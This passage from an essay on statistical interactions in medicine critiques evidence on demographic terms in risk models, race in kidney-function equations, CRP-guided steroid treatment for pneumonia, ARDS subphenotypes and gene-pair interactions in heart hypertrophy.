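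The same model contained an interaction between age and blood pressure. A systolic pressure of 180 raised predicted risk more in younger people than in older people. Lundberg and colleagues describe this as greater concern about "early onset" high blood pressure. But a reading taken at the survey does not show when the high pressure began. A 70-year-old with a reading of 180 may have had high pressure since age 40, while others with the same history had died before the survey.

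### Cancer in younger patients with pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues also offer a biological explanation for an interaction between age and cancer. In their model's surface for these two features, the risk of dying from pneumonia is highest for the youngest cancer patients and declines for older ones, while for patients without cancer it rises with age. They suggest that the youngest cancer patients probably had childhood cancers that were still uncured when the patients turned 18, and that the interaction likely reflects a difference between childhood and adult cancers.

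The data could not show whether childhood cancer explains the pattern, because the model's only information about cancer was whether a patient had it, not its type, its stage or the patient's age at diagnosis. Cancer type alone might produce the pattern. Leukaemias and lymphomas make up a larger share of cancers in young adults than in older ones, and both the diseases and their treatment weaken the immune system. Many older men have slow-growing prostate cancer, which has little effect on whether they survive pneumonia. If childhood cancer is the explanation, the extra risk should be concentrated in young adults whose cancer began before 18.

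Patient selection could have strengthened or weakened the interaction. Some old people with advanced cancer stay at home or in a hospice when they develop pneumonia, and die there. Their absence from hospital data would make cancer look less dangerous in old age, which matches the pattern in the model. But doctors may admit young patients with cancer even when their pneumonia is mild, and admit those without cancer only when it is severe. That would make cancer look less dangerous in the young, so the true interaction could be larger than the one in the model.

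The model also adds the surface to the age curve, which rises from about −0.25 below age 50 to 0.35 at 86. If the surface gave cancer patients 0.5 at age 20 and −0.1 at age 86, the two would add up to 0.25 at both ages, so the patients' predicted risk would be the same even though the surface fell steeply. Most patients were between 60 and 90, and the plot has no error bars to show how uncertain the surface is for the few young people with cancer.

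All these scores are in log-odds. Suppose cancer raises the risk of death from 2% to 10% in young patients and from 20% to 32% in old ones. Cancer then multiplies the odds of death by 5.4 in the young and 1.9 in the old, but adds 8 percentage points to the risk in the young and 12 in the old. If total risk really fell with age among cancer patients and rose among everyone else, a change of scale could not remove the interaction, but the surface alone does not establish that risk follows this pattern.

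### Significant in men but not in women

Demographic interactions are even harder to interpret in small studies. In *Diabetes and all-cause mortality in hemodialysis*, Aylı, Ikhlef and colleagues (2026) followed 252 dialysis patients in Ankara, half of whom had diabetes. Over 68 months, 66 patients died. The researchers tested whether the association between diabetes and death differed by sex and found no significant interaction (p = 0.359). They nevertheless describe "a notable sex-specific pattern", because diabetes was associated with a higher death rate in men (hazard ratio 2.12, 95% interval 1.12 to 4.02) but not in women (1.00, interval 0.41 to 2.43). They conclude that the overall association was mainly due to male patients.

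A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the effect differs between the groups. If diabetes were equally harmful in both sexes and a study had a 50% chance of detecting the harm in each, the result would be significant in exactly one sex half of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). With a 70% chance in men and a 30% chance in women, this would happen 58% of the time, usually with the significant result in men. Aylı and colleagues studied 159 men and 93 women.

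The relevant comparison is the ratio of the two hazard ratios, which is 2.12, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 6.3 calculated from the published intervals. The hazard ratio for diabetes could therefore be about six times as large in men as in women, or somewhat smaller. The interval for women also includes the estimate for men. A non-significant test on 252 people is not evidence that the sexes are alike either, because in the Swedish simulation of diet and sex, even a test on 47,770 people usually missed a modest interaction.

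Aylı and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of dialysis patients found the opposite pattern, with a hazard ratio of 2.93 in women and 1.99 in men. They suggest that the results may differ because few women died, because treatment and other illnesses differed, or because their patients had already survived years on dialysis. They had no cause-of-death data and did not systematically measure markers of inflammation. They still recommend closer control of blood sugar "particularly for male patients with diabetes", but their interaction test does not support this recommendation.

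Abdo, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoided this mistake in *Stage-dependent predictors of atrial fibrillation recurrence after catheter ablation*. They studied 419 patients who had a procedure to destroy the heart tissue that triggers atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They divided patients into four groups by whether the fibrillation was intermittent or persistent and by the time since diagnosis, then tested directly whether the association between sex and recurrence differed between groups. The association did differ (p = 0.0042), and the result remained significant after correction for testing three features.

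The size of the interaction is much less certain. The odds ratio for women against men was 14.46 times as high in recent-onset persistent fibrillation as in early intermittent fibrillation, with a 95% interval from 2.64 to 79.29. The persistent group had only ten recurrences among 62 patients, 7 among 16 women and 3 among 46 men. If two of those recurrences had occurred in men instead of women, the estimate of 14.46 would have been about 4.8. A statistical method designed for small samples still gave 12.48, with an interval from 2.39 to 65.06, but it can't make up for having so few patients.

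No woman in this group smoked or drank alcohol, so sex was partly a proxy for both habits. Smoking does not explain the difference, because among non-smokers the fibrillation returned in 43.8% of women and 8.3% of men. Patients received additional, longer heart monitoring only when symptoms prompted it, so differences in reporting symptoms could have affected whose recurrences were recorded. But such differences could explain the interaction only if they were larger in this group than in the others.

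Abdo and colleagues propose that oestrogen may affect how the heart's upper chambers change as fibrillation becomes persistent, but they did not measure hormones or heart scarring. Patients in this group were 61 on average, so most of the women had probably passed menopause. The explanation would also have to account for the lack of a clear sex difference in long-standing persistent fibrillation. Abdo and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies, which is appropriate given that there were only ten recurrences.

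### The race coefficient in kidney equations

The best-documented case of a biological explanation for a demographic term concerns race and creatinine. Doctors seldom measure how fast the kidneys filter blood and usually estimate it from creatinine instead. The Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study found that Black participants had higher measured filtration than other participants with the same creatinine, so its equation included a coefficient for race. The widely used 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.

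The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine. According to *Students’ perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare*, researchers made this claim without physiological evidence, and it gained acceptance because the study was large and measured filtration directly. Those strengths supported the association with race but did not show that muscle explained it.

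In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation in 1,248 members of CRIC, the cohort that also supplied Lundberg and colleagues' kidney data. They measured filtration with an injected tracer and checked how far body composition and creatinine production accounted for the difference.

| Added to creatinine, age and sex | Higher filtration in Black participants |
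|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% |
| Fat-free mass | 12.4% |
| Height | 12.0% |
| Creatinine excreted in urine over 24 hours | 10.7% |
| Phase angle (an electrical measure of body composition) | 10.5% |
| Several of these together | 8.7% |

The combined measures explained only about a third of the difference. Muscle may explain more than that, because electrical measurements estimate it imperfectly and people often collect their urine incompletely. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a British study, cites an analysis of CRIC in which accounting for body composition reduced the correction from 20% to 3.3%. Muscle probably accounts for some of the difference, but how much is uncertain.

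Genetic research has since suggested another mechanism. In *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene*, Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025) studied 18,979 Americans with African and European ancestry and no diagnosed kidney disease. Variants near GATM were associated with higher creatinine. The gene encodes an enzyme that helps make creatine, which the body turns into creatinine. The leading variant had a frequency of 41% in people of African ancestry and 0.1% in people of European ancestry. Accounting for a score based on ten variants removed the association between African ancestry and creatinine.

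That last result probably overstates how much the variants explain. Sharma and colleagues chose them partly because their frequencies differ between ancestries, and they built and tested the score on the same people. Extra creatinine production should also appear in the urine, yet adjusting for urinary creatinine removed little of the difference in CRIC. Still, three kinds of genetic analysis pointed to the same region, and earlier data linked the variants to higher activity of the GATM gene. If GATM contributes to the difference, some of what doctors attributed to muscle mass comes from how much creatine the body makes.

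### From a main effect to an interaction

The race coefficient was a main effect, not an interaction, because it multiplied the estimate by the same factor at every age and creatinine level. Hsu and colleagues also tried adding an interaction between race and creatinine, but it did not meaningfully improve the estimates. The case is still relevant because the biological explanation was weakly supported even though the association was real, appeared in several studies and improved prediction. A biological explanation for an interaction is harder to test because it has to account for a difference between two differences.

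A main effect on a measurement can also create an interaction in a risk model. Suppose that the risk of kidney failure depends only on filtration, and that Black patients have 12.8% higher filtration at the same creatinine. A low creatinine level might correspond to a filtration of 60 in other patients and 68 in Black patients, with a 1% risk at both. A high level might correspond to 20 and 23, with risks of 40% and 33%. High creatinine then adds 39 percentage points to the risk in other patients and 32 in Black patients. A model of these risks would contain an interaction of −7 percentage points only because the same creatinine level corresponds to different filtration in the two groups. A researcher who didn't realize this might look for something that protects Black patients' kidneys.

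Replacing creatinine with cystatin C should remove this interaction. In CRIC, cystatin C levels differed by only 0.03% on average between Black and other participants with the same measured filtration. A researcher who finds that race interacts with a blood test should therefore first check whether the test measures the same thing equally well in each group.

### Keeping demographic terms for prediction

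Developers can keep an interaction term even if they reject a biological interpretation of it. SCORE2 has separate equations for men and women and allows the weight of each risk factor to change with age, because this makes its predictions more accurate. A doctor can use those predictions without knowing why the weights change.

Removing race from the creatinine equation made its estimates less accurate for Black participants in CRIC. The share of estimates within 10% of measured filtration fell from 42% to 31%, and the equation without race underestimated filtration by a median of 4 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size). Underestimates can lead doctors to withhold a drug or prescribe too low a dose.

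The coefficient could also cause harm. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* examined Black patients with measured filtration between 15 and 45. The equation with the race coefficient overestimated their filtration by 3.1 units on average, while the equation without it underestimated filtration by 1.7. An overestimate in this range can delay eligibility for a kidney transplant. A term that improves accuracy in some patients can therefore reduce it in others.

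In 2021, researchers refitted the creatinine equation without race instead of deleting the race coefficient. The new equation divided the error between the groups. In separate validation data, it underestimated filtration by a median of 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all American laboratories adopt the equation immediately.

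Some researchers still favour using group information. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that the new equation would remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from a projected 5.51 million non-Black adults. The equation tends to overestimate filtration in this group, so some of these adults probably do have the disease. A newer European equation, described in *Importance of Creatinine Generation Rate in Estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate*, divides a patient's creatinine by the average for healthy people in the same population.

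The argument for a demographic term is strongest when the factor it stands in for hasn't been measured. In CRIC, when filtration was estimated from cystatin C instead of creatinine, 41% of estimates for Black participants were within 10% of the measured value without a race term, and adding one brought no meaningful improvement. Developers who have such a measurement can drop the demographic term with little loss of accuracy. Otherwise, they can compare the model's errors in each group with and without the term before deciding whether to keep it.

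## Markers that change the effect of a randomised treatment

In hospital records, doctors' decisions about whom to treat can create an interaction between two blood tests, as in the dialysis example. In a randomised trial, treatment is assigned at random, so researchers can look for an interaction between the treatment and a recorded feature and establish effect modification without knowing why the feature matters.

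### What randomisation secures

Let T be 1 for patients assigned to a drug and 0 for those assigned to placebo. M is a marker measured before the assignment, and Y₁ and Y₀ are again a patient's outcomes with and without the drug. Because chance determines T, it is unrelated to M, Y₁, Y₀ and everything else about the patient. At any level m of the marker, it follows that

E[Y | T=1, M=m] − E[Y | T=0, M=m] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | M=m].

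The left side is an observable difference, and the right side is the drug's average effect in patients with that marker level. If the effect differs between two levels, M is an effect modifier, whether or not it causes anything.

In an invented example, steroids reduce the risk of death from 30% to 15% in bacterial pneumonia but have no effect in other pneumonia, where the risk is 10%. Bacterial infection causes 30% of cases, but nobody records which ones. CRP is high in 80% of bacterial cases and 20% of the rest, and CRP itself has no effect on survival.

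| | Risk with placebo | Risk with steroids | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High CRP | 22.6% | 13.2% | 9.5 points |
| Low CRP | 11.9% | 10.5% | 1.5 points |

In the earlier example, a hidden illness made two harmless markers appear to cause deaths together. In this one, a hidden infection means the treatment's effect really does differ with CRP, so a doctor could use CRP to decide whom to treat. But a drug that only removed CRP from the blood would save nobody.

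Randomisation also prevents a marker's curved effect from imitating an interaction with the treatment. The product x₁x₂ could stand in for x₁² because the two features were correlated. If T is coded as −1 or +1 with equal chance, its average is zero and it is independent of M, so

Cov(M², T·M) = E[T]·E[M³] − E[M²]·E[T]·E[M] = 0.

In a linear model, the product T·M can therefore absorb part of the curve only by chance. Matuschek and Kliegl recommended this kind of experiment for separating curves from interactions. The choice of scale can still create or remove an interaction.

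Randomisation gives this protection only for markers measured before treatment. The CANTOS analysis lacked it because it compared patients by how far their IL-6 fell on the drug. Randomisation also does not prevent false positives when researchers examine many markers. For example, Smit, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *The heterogeneous treatment effect of adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids*, describe a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries in which the benefit varied with the patient's month of birth (p < 0.001).

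The size of an interaction can also change from one hospital to another. If only 10% of pneumonia cases in the example were bacterial, steroids would reduce the risk in patients with high CRP by 4.6 points instead of 9.5.

### A model trained to predict benefit

Doctors have long disagreed about whether to give steroids to people who catch pneumonia outside hospital. Steroids suppress the inflammation that can damage the lungs, but they also raise blood sugar and weaken defences against infection. *Predicting benefit from adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids in community-acquired pneumonia* (Smit, Van Der Zee and colleagues, 2025) combined patient records from eight placebo-controlled trials. Among 3,224 patients, 6.6% of those assigned to steroids died within 30 days, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to placebo (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.94).

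They then looked for patients who benefited more than others. An ordinary prediction model estimates who will die, but theirs estimated how much steroids would change the risk. It contained only the treatment and its interactions with 20 baseline features:

log-odds of death = T(β₀ + β₁M₁ + … + β₂₀M₂₀).

With T coded as −1 or +1, the log odds ratio for steroids is twice the expression in brackets. The fitting method, the LASSO, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λΣ|βⱼ|, which sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Smit and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, λ, by leaving out one trial at a time and checking how well the model ranked that trial's patients by benefit.

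The model, trained on six trials with 1,869 patients, kept only the interaction with CRP. White-cell count and urea, the pair in Lundberg and colleagues' kidney plot, were among the 19 features that dropped out. Their removal is weak evidence that they don't matter, because the six trials included only 92 deaths and the penalty removes weak interactions along with false ones.

In October 2023, before they received the data from the last two trials, Smit and colleagues published the trained model and their plan for testing it. They therefore could not adjust the model to suit the test patients.

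### The result in two unseen trials

The model predicted a benefit for patients with CRP above 204 milligrams per litre. Smit and colleagues also tested the common belief that steroids help most in severe pneumonia. They measured severity with the pneumonia severity index, an established score that predicts death.

| Patients in the two test trials | Deaths with placebo | Deaths with steroids | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value for interaction |
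|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP above 204 | 13.0% | 6.1% | 0.43 (0.25–0.76) | 0.026 |
| CRP 204 or below | 13.2% | 13.0% | 0.98 (0.63–1.50) | |
| More severe | 14.1% | 10.9% | 0.75 (0.52–1.06) | 0.33 |
| Less severe | 8.0% | 3.4% | 0.40 (0.12–1.36) | |

Among patients given placebo, those with high and low CRP died at almost the same rate, so this split alone would have been useless for predicting their deaths. Yet one group benefited from the treatment and the other apparently did not. The severity score predicted deaths but not the relative benefit of treatment. A feature's importance in an ordinary prediction model is therefore a poor guide to whether it modifies a treatment's effect.

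The equal death rates with placebo also make the choice of scale less important for CRP. Patients with high CRP had a 6.6 percentage point larger reduction in risk and a clearly lower odds ratio. The scale did matter for severity, because across all eight trials steroids reduced deaths by 3.3 percentage points in severe pneumonia and 0.8 points in milder cases, while the odds ratios were similar (0.72 and 0.60). Doctors could therefore reasonably use severity to decide whom to treat, even if severity doesn't change how the drug works.

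The CRP result is imprecise despite its successful test. The odds ratio for steroids in patients with high CRP was 0.44 times the odds ratio in the rest, with a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.89, calculated from the published figures. Only 59 patients with high CRP died. Three more deaths among those who received steroids would have raised the p-value for the interaction to about 0.06.

More flexible methods, including one that combines many decision trees to estimate treatment effects, did better than the LASSO model in the training trials but worse in the test trials. When the LASSO model could include thresholds, it selected glucose as well as CRP but did no better. Randomisation had removed confounding from the training data, but these methods could still fit noise.

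### Differences between the trials

Each trial randomly assigned patients to steroids or placebo, but which trial a patient entered was not random. The two test trials used different steroids in different countries. Median CRP was 249 in the French trial, CAPE COD, which found a clear benefit, and 106 in the American trial, ESCAPe, which found none. Anything else that made steroids work better in the French trial could therefore look like an effect of CRP.

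Suppose that 70% of patients in one trial have high CRP, and that its drug reduces everyone's risk by 7 points. In a second trial of the same size, 30% have high CRP and the drug does nothing. When the trials are pooled, the average reduction is 4.9 points among patients with high CRP and 2.1 among the rest, even though CRP doesn't change the drug's effect in either trial. Statisticians call this aggregation bias.

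When Smit and colleagues adjusted for it, the interaction became weaker. They point out that two trials are too few for a reliable adjustment, and that the interaction had the same direction in seven of the eight trials. It was also stronger within ESCAPe than within CAPE COD. Differences between the trials are therefore unlikely to explain the whole interaction, but they may have made it look larger.

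Other results are less favourable. In two further trials that did not meet the inclusion criteria, steroids had no benefit in patients above or below the CRP threshold. The later review by Smit and colleagues also describes an earlier analysis of individual patient records, which split patients at a CRP of 188 and found no significant difference. Five of the earlier analysis's trials were among the eight in the review, so the evidence for CRP depends heavily on the newer trials.

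### REMAP-CAP and the treatment guidelines

A large trial published after the CRP model found no overall benefit from steroids. The REMAP-CAP Investigators (2025), in *Effect of hydrocortisone on mortality in patients with severe community-acquired pneumonia*, assigned 536 intensive-care patients to seven days of hydrocortisone and 122 to no steroid. Within 90 days, 15% of the hydrocortisone group and 9.8% of the control group died. The investigators stopped enrolling patients in this comparison because the chance that hydrocortisone reduced deaths by more than 20% had fallen below 5%. They conclude that a large reduction in deaths is unlikely, but do not rule out a smaller benefit or some harm.

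The higher death rate with hydrocortisone is weak evidence of harm, because only 12 patients in the control group died. The Bottom Line's *REMAP CAP*, a critical summary for intensive-care doctors, gives an adjusted odds ratio of 1.56 with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 3.31. Doctors and patients knew who was receiving hydrocortisone, and 23% of the control group received some steroid for other reasons. The groups were unequal in size because some hospitals did not offer a no-steroid option and a labelling error assigned too many patients to hydrocortisone.

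REMAP-CAP used the same daily dose as CAPE COD, 200 milligrams, which makes their different results harder to explain. In *Hydrocortisone in Severe Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2023), the main report of CAPE COD, doctors adjusted the length of treatment to each patient's progress, whereas REMAP-CAP fixed it at seven days. CAPE COD also excluded patients with influenza. Another possible explanation is that REMAP-CAP's patients had lower CRP, but nobody can check this yet because the trial's CRP levels remain unpublished. According to Smit and colleagues' review, nobody had reported as of April 2026 whether hydrocortisone's effect in REMAP-CAP varied with CRP.

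Such an analysis would be useful but could not settle the question. If half the deaths in each group were among patients with CRP above 204, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two odds ratios would run from about a quarter of the estimate to almost four times it. Even if the analysis exactly repeated the earlier result of 0.44, the interval would run from 0.12 to 1.6. Smit and colleagues recognise this and say that the direction of the difference would strengthen or weaken their hypothesis.

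Guidelines still recommend steroids according to severity. European guidelines from 2023 restrict them to pneumonia patients with septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection, while American guidelines from 2024 and 2025 recommend them more broadly in severe pneumonia. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *From severity-guided to C-reactive protein–guided corticosteroid treatment*, object that the latest American guideline acknowledges the CRP result without justifying the choice of severity instead. They argue well that the evidence for severity is weak, since two of the three recent trials in severe pneumonia found no benefit from steroids, but that does not make the evidence for CRP strong enough to replace severity as the criterion.

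Some advice to doctors already overstates the result. *Do patients with severe community-acquired bacterial pneumonia benefit from systemic corticosteroids?* reports that patients with CRP below the threshold did not benefit. But the odds ratio interval for those patients, 0.63 to 1.50, is consistent with anything from a 37% reduction in the odds of death to a 50% increase.

### What high CRP may stand for

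The trials support the hypothesis that steroids save more lives among pneumonia patients with high CRP. Because patients were randomly assigned to receive steroids or not, the trials provide evidence about a treatment's effect, which the plot of white cells and urea did not. They are not evidence that CRP contributes to the deaths or that lowering it would prevent them. In ZEUS, ziltivekimab greatly lowered CRP without protecting the heart or kidneys. Steroids also lower CRP, but they affect many other processes too.

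In their review, Smit and colleagues propose that CRP reflects the strength of the inflammatory response, because the signals that steroids suppress also cause the body to make CRP. This is plausible, but CRP might instead identify bacterial infections, as in the invented example. The odds ratio for steroids was 1.69 (0.58 to 4.88) among patients with viral pneumonia, compared with 0.57 (0.40 to 0.81) among the others. The estimates for viral pneumonia suggested harm both above and below the CRP threshold. This analysis was not planned in advance and the difference between the groups was not significant, but if it is real, CRP alone would be an unsafe guide to treatment.

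The threshold of 204 is the CRP level at which a straight line for the predicted effect crosses zero, and it has no particular biological meaning. If the log odds ratio fell by 0.2 for every 100 milligrams of CRP, a treatment whose log odds ratio was 0.1 lower in every patient would move the threshold from 204 to 154, even though the biology of CRP would be the same. Smit and colleagues found similar results with other thresholds around 200.

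A single CRP measurement also depends on when it is taken. A patient who reaches hospital soon after falling ill might have a level of 150 that is still rising, and antibiotics might already have lowered another patient's level. These patients could miss a useful treatment if doctors applied the threshold strictly.

### The "hyperinflammatory" class in lung failure

Other researchers, studying acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), first classify patients and then test whether treatment works differently in each class. ARDS is a sudden failure of the lungs that can follow pneumonia, sepsis or injury. Doctors diagnose it from low blood oxygen and chest images, so patients with the same diagnosis may have different diseases.

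In *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes and differential response to simvastatin*, Calfee, Delucchi and colleagues (2018) applied latent class analysis to 539 patients from HARP-2, a British and Irish trial of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that also reduces inflammation. Latent class analysis assumes that patients belong to a few hidden groups with different typical measurements. It estimates those typical measurements and how likely each patient is to belong to each group. The analysis used measurements from the start of the trial and did not use outcomes.

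The analysis divided the patients into two classes. The "hyperinflammatory" class, 35% of patients, had a median IL-6 of 348 picograms per millilitre, compared with 79 in the other class. Its average creatinine and its median bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, were also twice as high. Calfee and colleagues note that organ failure could be a cause or a result of the biological differences. The class could therefore almost as reasonably be called "multiple organ failure". Average CRP differed only modestly, at 208 against 174, so a CRP threshold would not reproduce these classes.

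| Deaths within 28 days | Placebo | Simvastatin | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperinflammatory class | 45% | 32% | 13 points |
| Other class | 16% | 17% | −1 point |

The test for an interaction between class and simvastatin was not significant (p = 0.14), although the trial is often cited as evidence that the two classes respond differently. Calfee and colleagues emphasise two smaller p-values. The first, below 0.0001, comes from comparing survival across all four groups in the table. It would be very small even if simvastatin had no effect, because one class had more than twice the death rate of the other. The second, 0.008, comes from comparing survival with simvastatin and placebo within the hyperinflammatory class. That comparison does not test whether the classes differ, which was also the problem with the separate results for men and women on dialysis. The value of 0.008 also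 depends on when patients died, since a simple comparison of the death rates, 45% and 32%, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

Calfee and colleagues openly report the failed interaction test and call for a new trial. They also warn about unmeasured confounders, because class was not randomised. Such confounders could weaken the claim that inflammation explains the different responses, but they would not bias the comparison of simvastatin with placebo within a class. Chance differences between groups of 84 and 102 patients could easily affect that comparison, however.

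### Repeating the test with other treatments

The next test of the idea used data from SAILS, a trial of another statin, rosuvastatin, in 745 patients whose lung failure was associated with infection. *Latent class analysis of ARDS subphenotypes* again divided the patients into two classes. The hyperinflammatory class included 40% of the patients, who were more likely to die than the others. But rosuvastatin did not improve outcomes in that class, and the difference in treatment response between the classes did not reappear.

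The difference between simvastatin and rosuvastatin may matter. *Baseline plasma IL-18 may predict simvastatin treatment response in patients with ARDS* reports that simvastatin, but not rosuvastatin, reduced the activity of an inflammatory protein complex in human immune cells in the laboratory. The study also found signs that simvastatin reduced deaths in patients with high levels of IL-18, a signal that this complex releases. These findings are a reason to test simvastatin again, but the clinical part used HARP-2 data, so it does not independently confirm the first result. The difference in HARP-2 may still have arisen by chance, which is the simpler explanation.

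Other treatments have produced similarly uncertain results. *The discovery of biological subphenotypes in ARDS* describes a trial comparing higher and lower ventilator pressure, the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Higher pressure was associated with fewer deaths in the hyperinflammatory class (40% versus 51%) and more deaths in the other class (24% versus 16%). A change of scale cannot remove such a reversal, but the interaction was barely significant (p = 0.049). Smit and colleagues' review reports that the interaction did not reappear in another trial and may have been a false positive. In a trial of intravenous fluids, giving more fluid was also associated with fewer deaths in the hyperinflammatory class and more in the other.

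All these analyses assigned patients to classes after the trials had ended. *Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)* (Reddy, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) showed that hospitals can classify patients in about an hour, using two inflammatory proteins and bicarbonate, a measure of acid in the blood. Of the 490 patients classified, 18% were hyperinflammatory, and 51% of these died within 60 days, compared with 28% of the other class. This confirms that the classes predict death, but the study did not assign any treatment, so it provides no new evidence that the classes respond differently to one.

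The PANTHER trial will test this directly. Staff determine each patient's class before randomising the patient to simvastatin, the anti-inflammatory drug baricitinib or usual care, according to the trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe* (2025). The first patient joined in November 2025, and recruitment should continue until May 2029. The trial has not yet reported results.

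PANTHER includes both classes, although its designers expect the drugs to work better in the hyperinflammatory one. According to a protocol document from Britain's NIHR, which funds the trial, they included both because the classes may overlap and because even patients in the less inflamed class have more inflammation than healthy people. Testing for an interaction also requires both classes. If a trial enrolled only hyperinflammatory patients and simvastatin worked, the result would not show whether the drug's effect depended on class.

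PANTHER may still be too small to detect a difference in deaths. It plans to enrol 1,563 patients, split among three treatments. If the split is equal and 18% of patients are hyperinflammatory, as in Reddy and colleagues' study, each group will have about 94 hyperinflammatory patients. The two groups in HARP-2 had 84 and 102. PANTHER's main outcome combines survival with the number of days a patient needs no support for breathing or circulation, so it can detect some benefits that a count of deaths would miss.

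## Gene interactions tested in the laboratory

A trial such as PANTHER randomises the treatment but not the patient's class, so it can establish effect modification but not causal interaction. Establishing causal interaction requires setting both variables, which researchers can do with two genes in cultured cells. In *Behind the Science*, an article from Stanford's medical school (Kay, 2026), the cardiologist Euan Ashley argues that the only way to show causality is "to go into cells and actually manipulate those genes".

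Ashley's group tested gene interactions in the laboratory in a study of cardiac hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that can lead to heart failure. *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) appeared first as a preprint, then in *Nature Cardiovascular Research* in June 2025. Epistasis is what geneticists call interaction, and the term is just as ambiguous. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* (Ignatieva and Ferreira, 2025) distinguishes functional epistasis, a mechanism inside cells, from statistical epistasis, a departure from additive effects in a population. Statistical epistasis depends on how common the variants are, much as SHAP interaction values depend on how common the features are.

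### How a random forest proposed gene pairs

The outcome was the mass of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, divided by body surface area. A neural network outlined the ventricle's wall in heart scans of 29,661 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research database, and the researchers converted the wall's volume to mass. The features were genetic variants, places in the DNA where people differ. Two conventional analyses, which test one variant at a time, reduced 15 million variants to 1,405. This step favours variants with an effect of their own, so it may have discarded pairs that matter only in combination.

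The 1,405 variants contained very little information about heart mass. Models that predicted the mass itself did worse than guessing the average for everyone. The researchers therefore compared people with the heaviest and lightest hearts for their sex and left out everyone in between. Their best model classified only 55% of people correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier attempt to predict diagnoses of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart, did no better than chance. Kay writes that the study established epistasis as "a key driver of cardiac hypertrophy", which is hard to reconcile with such weak predictions.

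The pairs came from a method called signed iterative random forests. It first trains a forest of 500 trees and scores how much each variant helped the predictions. It then trains a second forest in which the trees are more likely to consider variants with high scores, and repeats this once more. By the third forest, unhelpful variants rarely appear and the trees are more alike.

The algorithm then looks for combinations of variants that many decision paths share. It takes the variants on one randomly chosen path, keeps those that also occur on a second, and repeats this with further paths. A pair that occurs on half of all paths has a 1 in 4 chance of remaining after two such comparisons, compared with 1 in 400 for a pair that occurs on 5% of paths. "Signed" means that the algorithm also records whether a path required the presence or absence of each variant.

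Wang and colleagues repeated the search on 50 resampled groups of people and kept combinations that appeared in more than half of them. A combination also had to improve the predictions, and its members had to occur together more often than they would if each entered the trees independently. This last filter is meant to remove pairs whose effects simply add up.

People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a forest may use one variant in one run and its neighbour in the next. The researchers therefore grouped variants into regions and named each region after the nearest gene. They scored each person by the share of trees whose path used both regions of a pair, then compared the scores of people with heavy and light hearts. They did this with three definitions of "heavy" and "light", and three pairs passed under all three. Each pair included the region near CCDC141, a gene that researchers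 know little about. The other regions were near IGF1R, which regulates the heart's growth and metabolism, TTN, which encodes the giant muscle protein titin, and TNKS.

A pair of regions could pass the comparison of heavy and light hearts without interacting, because if each region simply added to heart mass, people with heavy hearts would still more often follow paths that contain the mass-raising variants of both. The evidence against additivity in people therefore comes mostly from the earlier filter. That filter depends on how trees choose their splits, and Lou and colleagues found that counts of shared paths can be a poor guide to interactions. The researchers who selected the pairs treat them as candidates for experiments and could not check them in a second population, because no other large cohort had both heart scans and genetic data.

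### DNA annotations and donated hearts

Wang and colleagues next looked for signs that these regions function in the heart. Over 88% of the variants in or closely linked to the CCDC141 and IGF1R regions lie in DNA that is active in the left ventricle. In the IGF1R region, 82% of the variants are associated with how active the IGF1R gene is. In the CCDC141 region, only 14% are associated with how active CCDC141 is, and more than half lie in DNA that touches the TTN gene when the chromosome folds. A variant near CCDC141 may therefore act through a different gene.

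These annotations make it more likely that the regions affect the heart. They provide little evidence about whether the regions interact, because we would expect the same annotations if the regions' effects simply added together.

The third kind of evidence came from 313 human hearts. Surgeons had removed 177 failing hearts during transplants, and the other 136 were donor hearts for which no recipient was found. In the donor hearts, CCDC141 and TTN tended to be active together, more strongly than nearly all other pairs of genes (p = 0.0026). The connection was weaker in the failing hearts. The published version, *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), reports the same pattern more broadly among genes linked to the candidate regions.

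But two genes can be active together without changing each other's effect on heart size. For example, samples with more muscle and less scar tissue would show more activity from every muscle gene. Tissue composition would then be a hidden cause, like the undiagnosed illness in the earlier example.

### Silencing genes singly and in pairs

In the final step, the researchers grew heart muscle cells from stem cells. Some came from a patient with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and carried a mutation that causes the disease; the others came from an unaffected person. To reduce the amount of protein made from a chosen gene, the researchers added short pieces of RNA that destroy the gene's messenger RNA. Control cells received scrambled RNA with no target. Two days later, a high-speed camera photographed the cells as they flowed through narrow channels, and software measured their size.

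The preprint gives these changes in the median cell diameter:

| Genes silenced | Healthy cells | Cells with the disease mutation |
|---|---|---|
| IGF1R | −6.6% | −5.3% |
| CCDC141 | no clear change | −3.2% |
| CCDC141 and IGF1R | −9.3% | −8.5% |
| CCDC141 and TTN | −5.8% | −3.3% |

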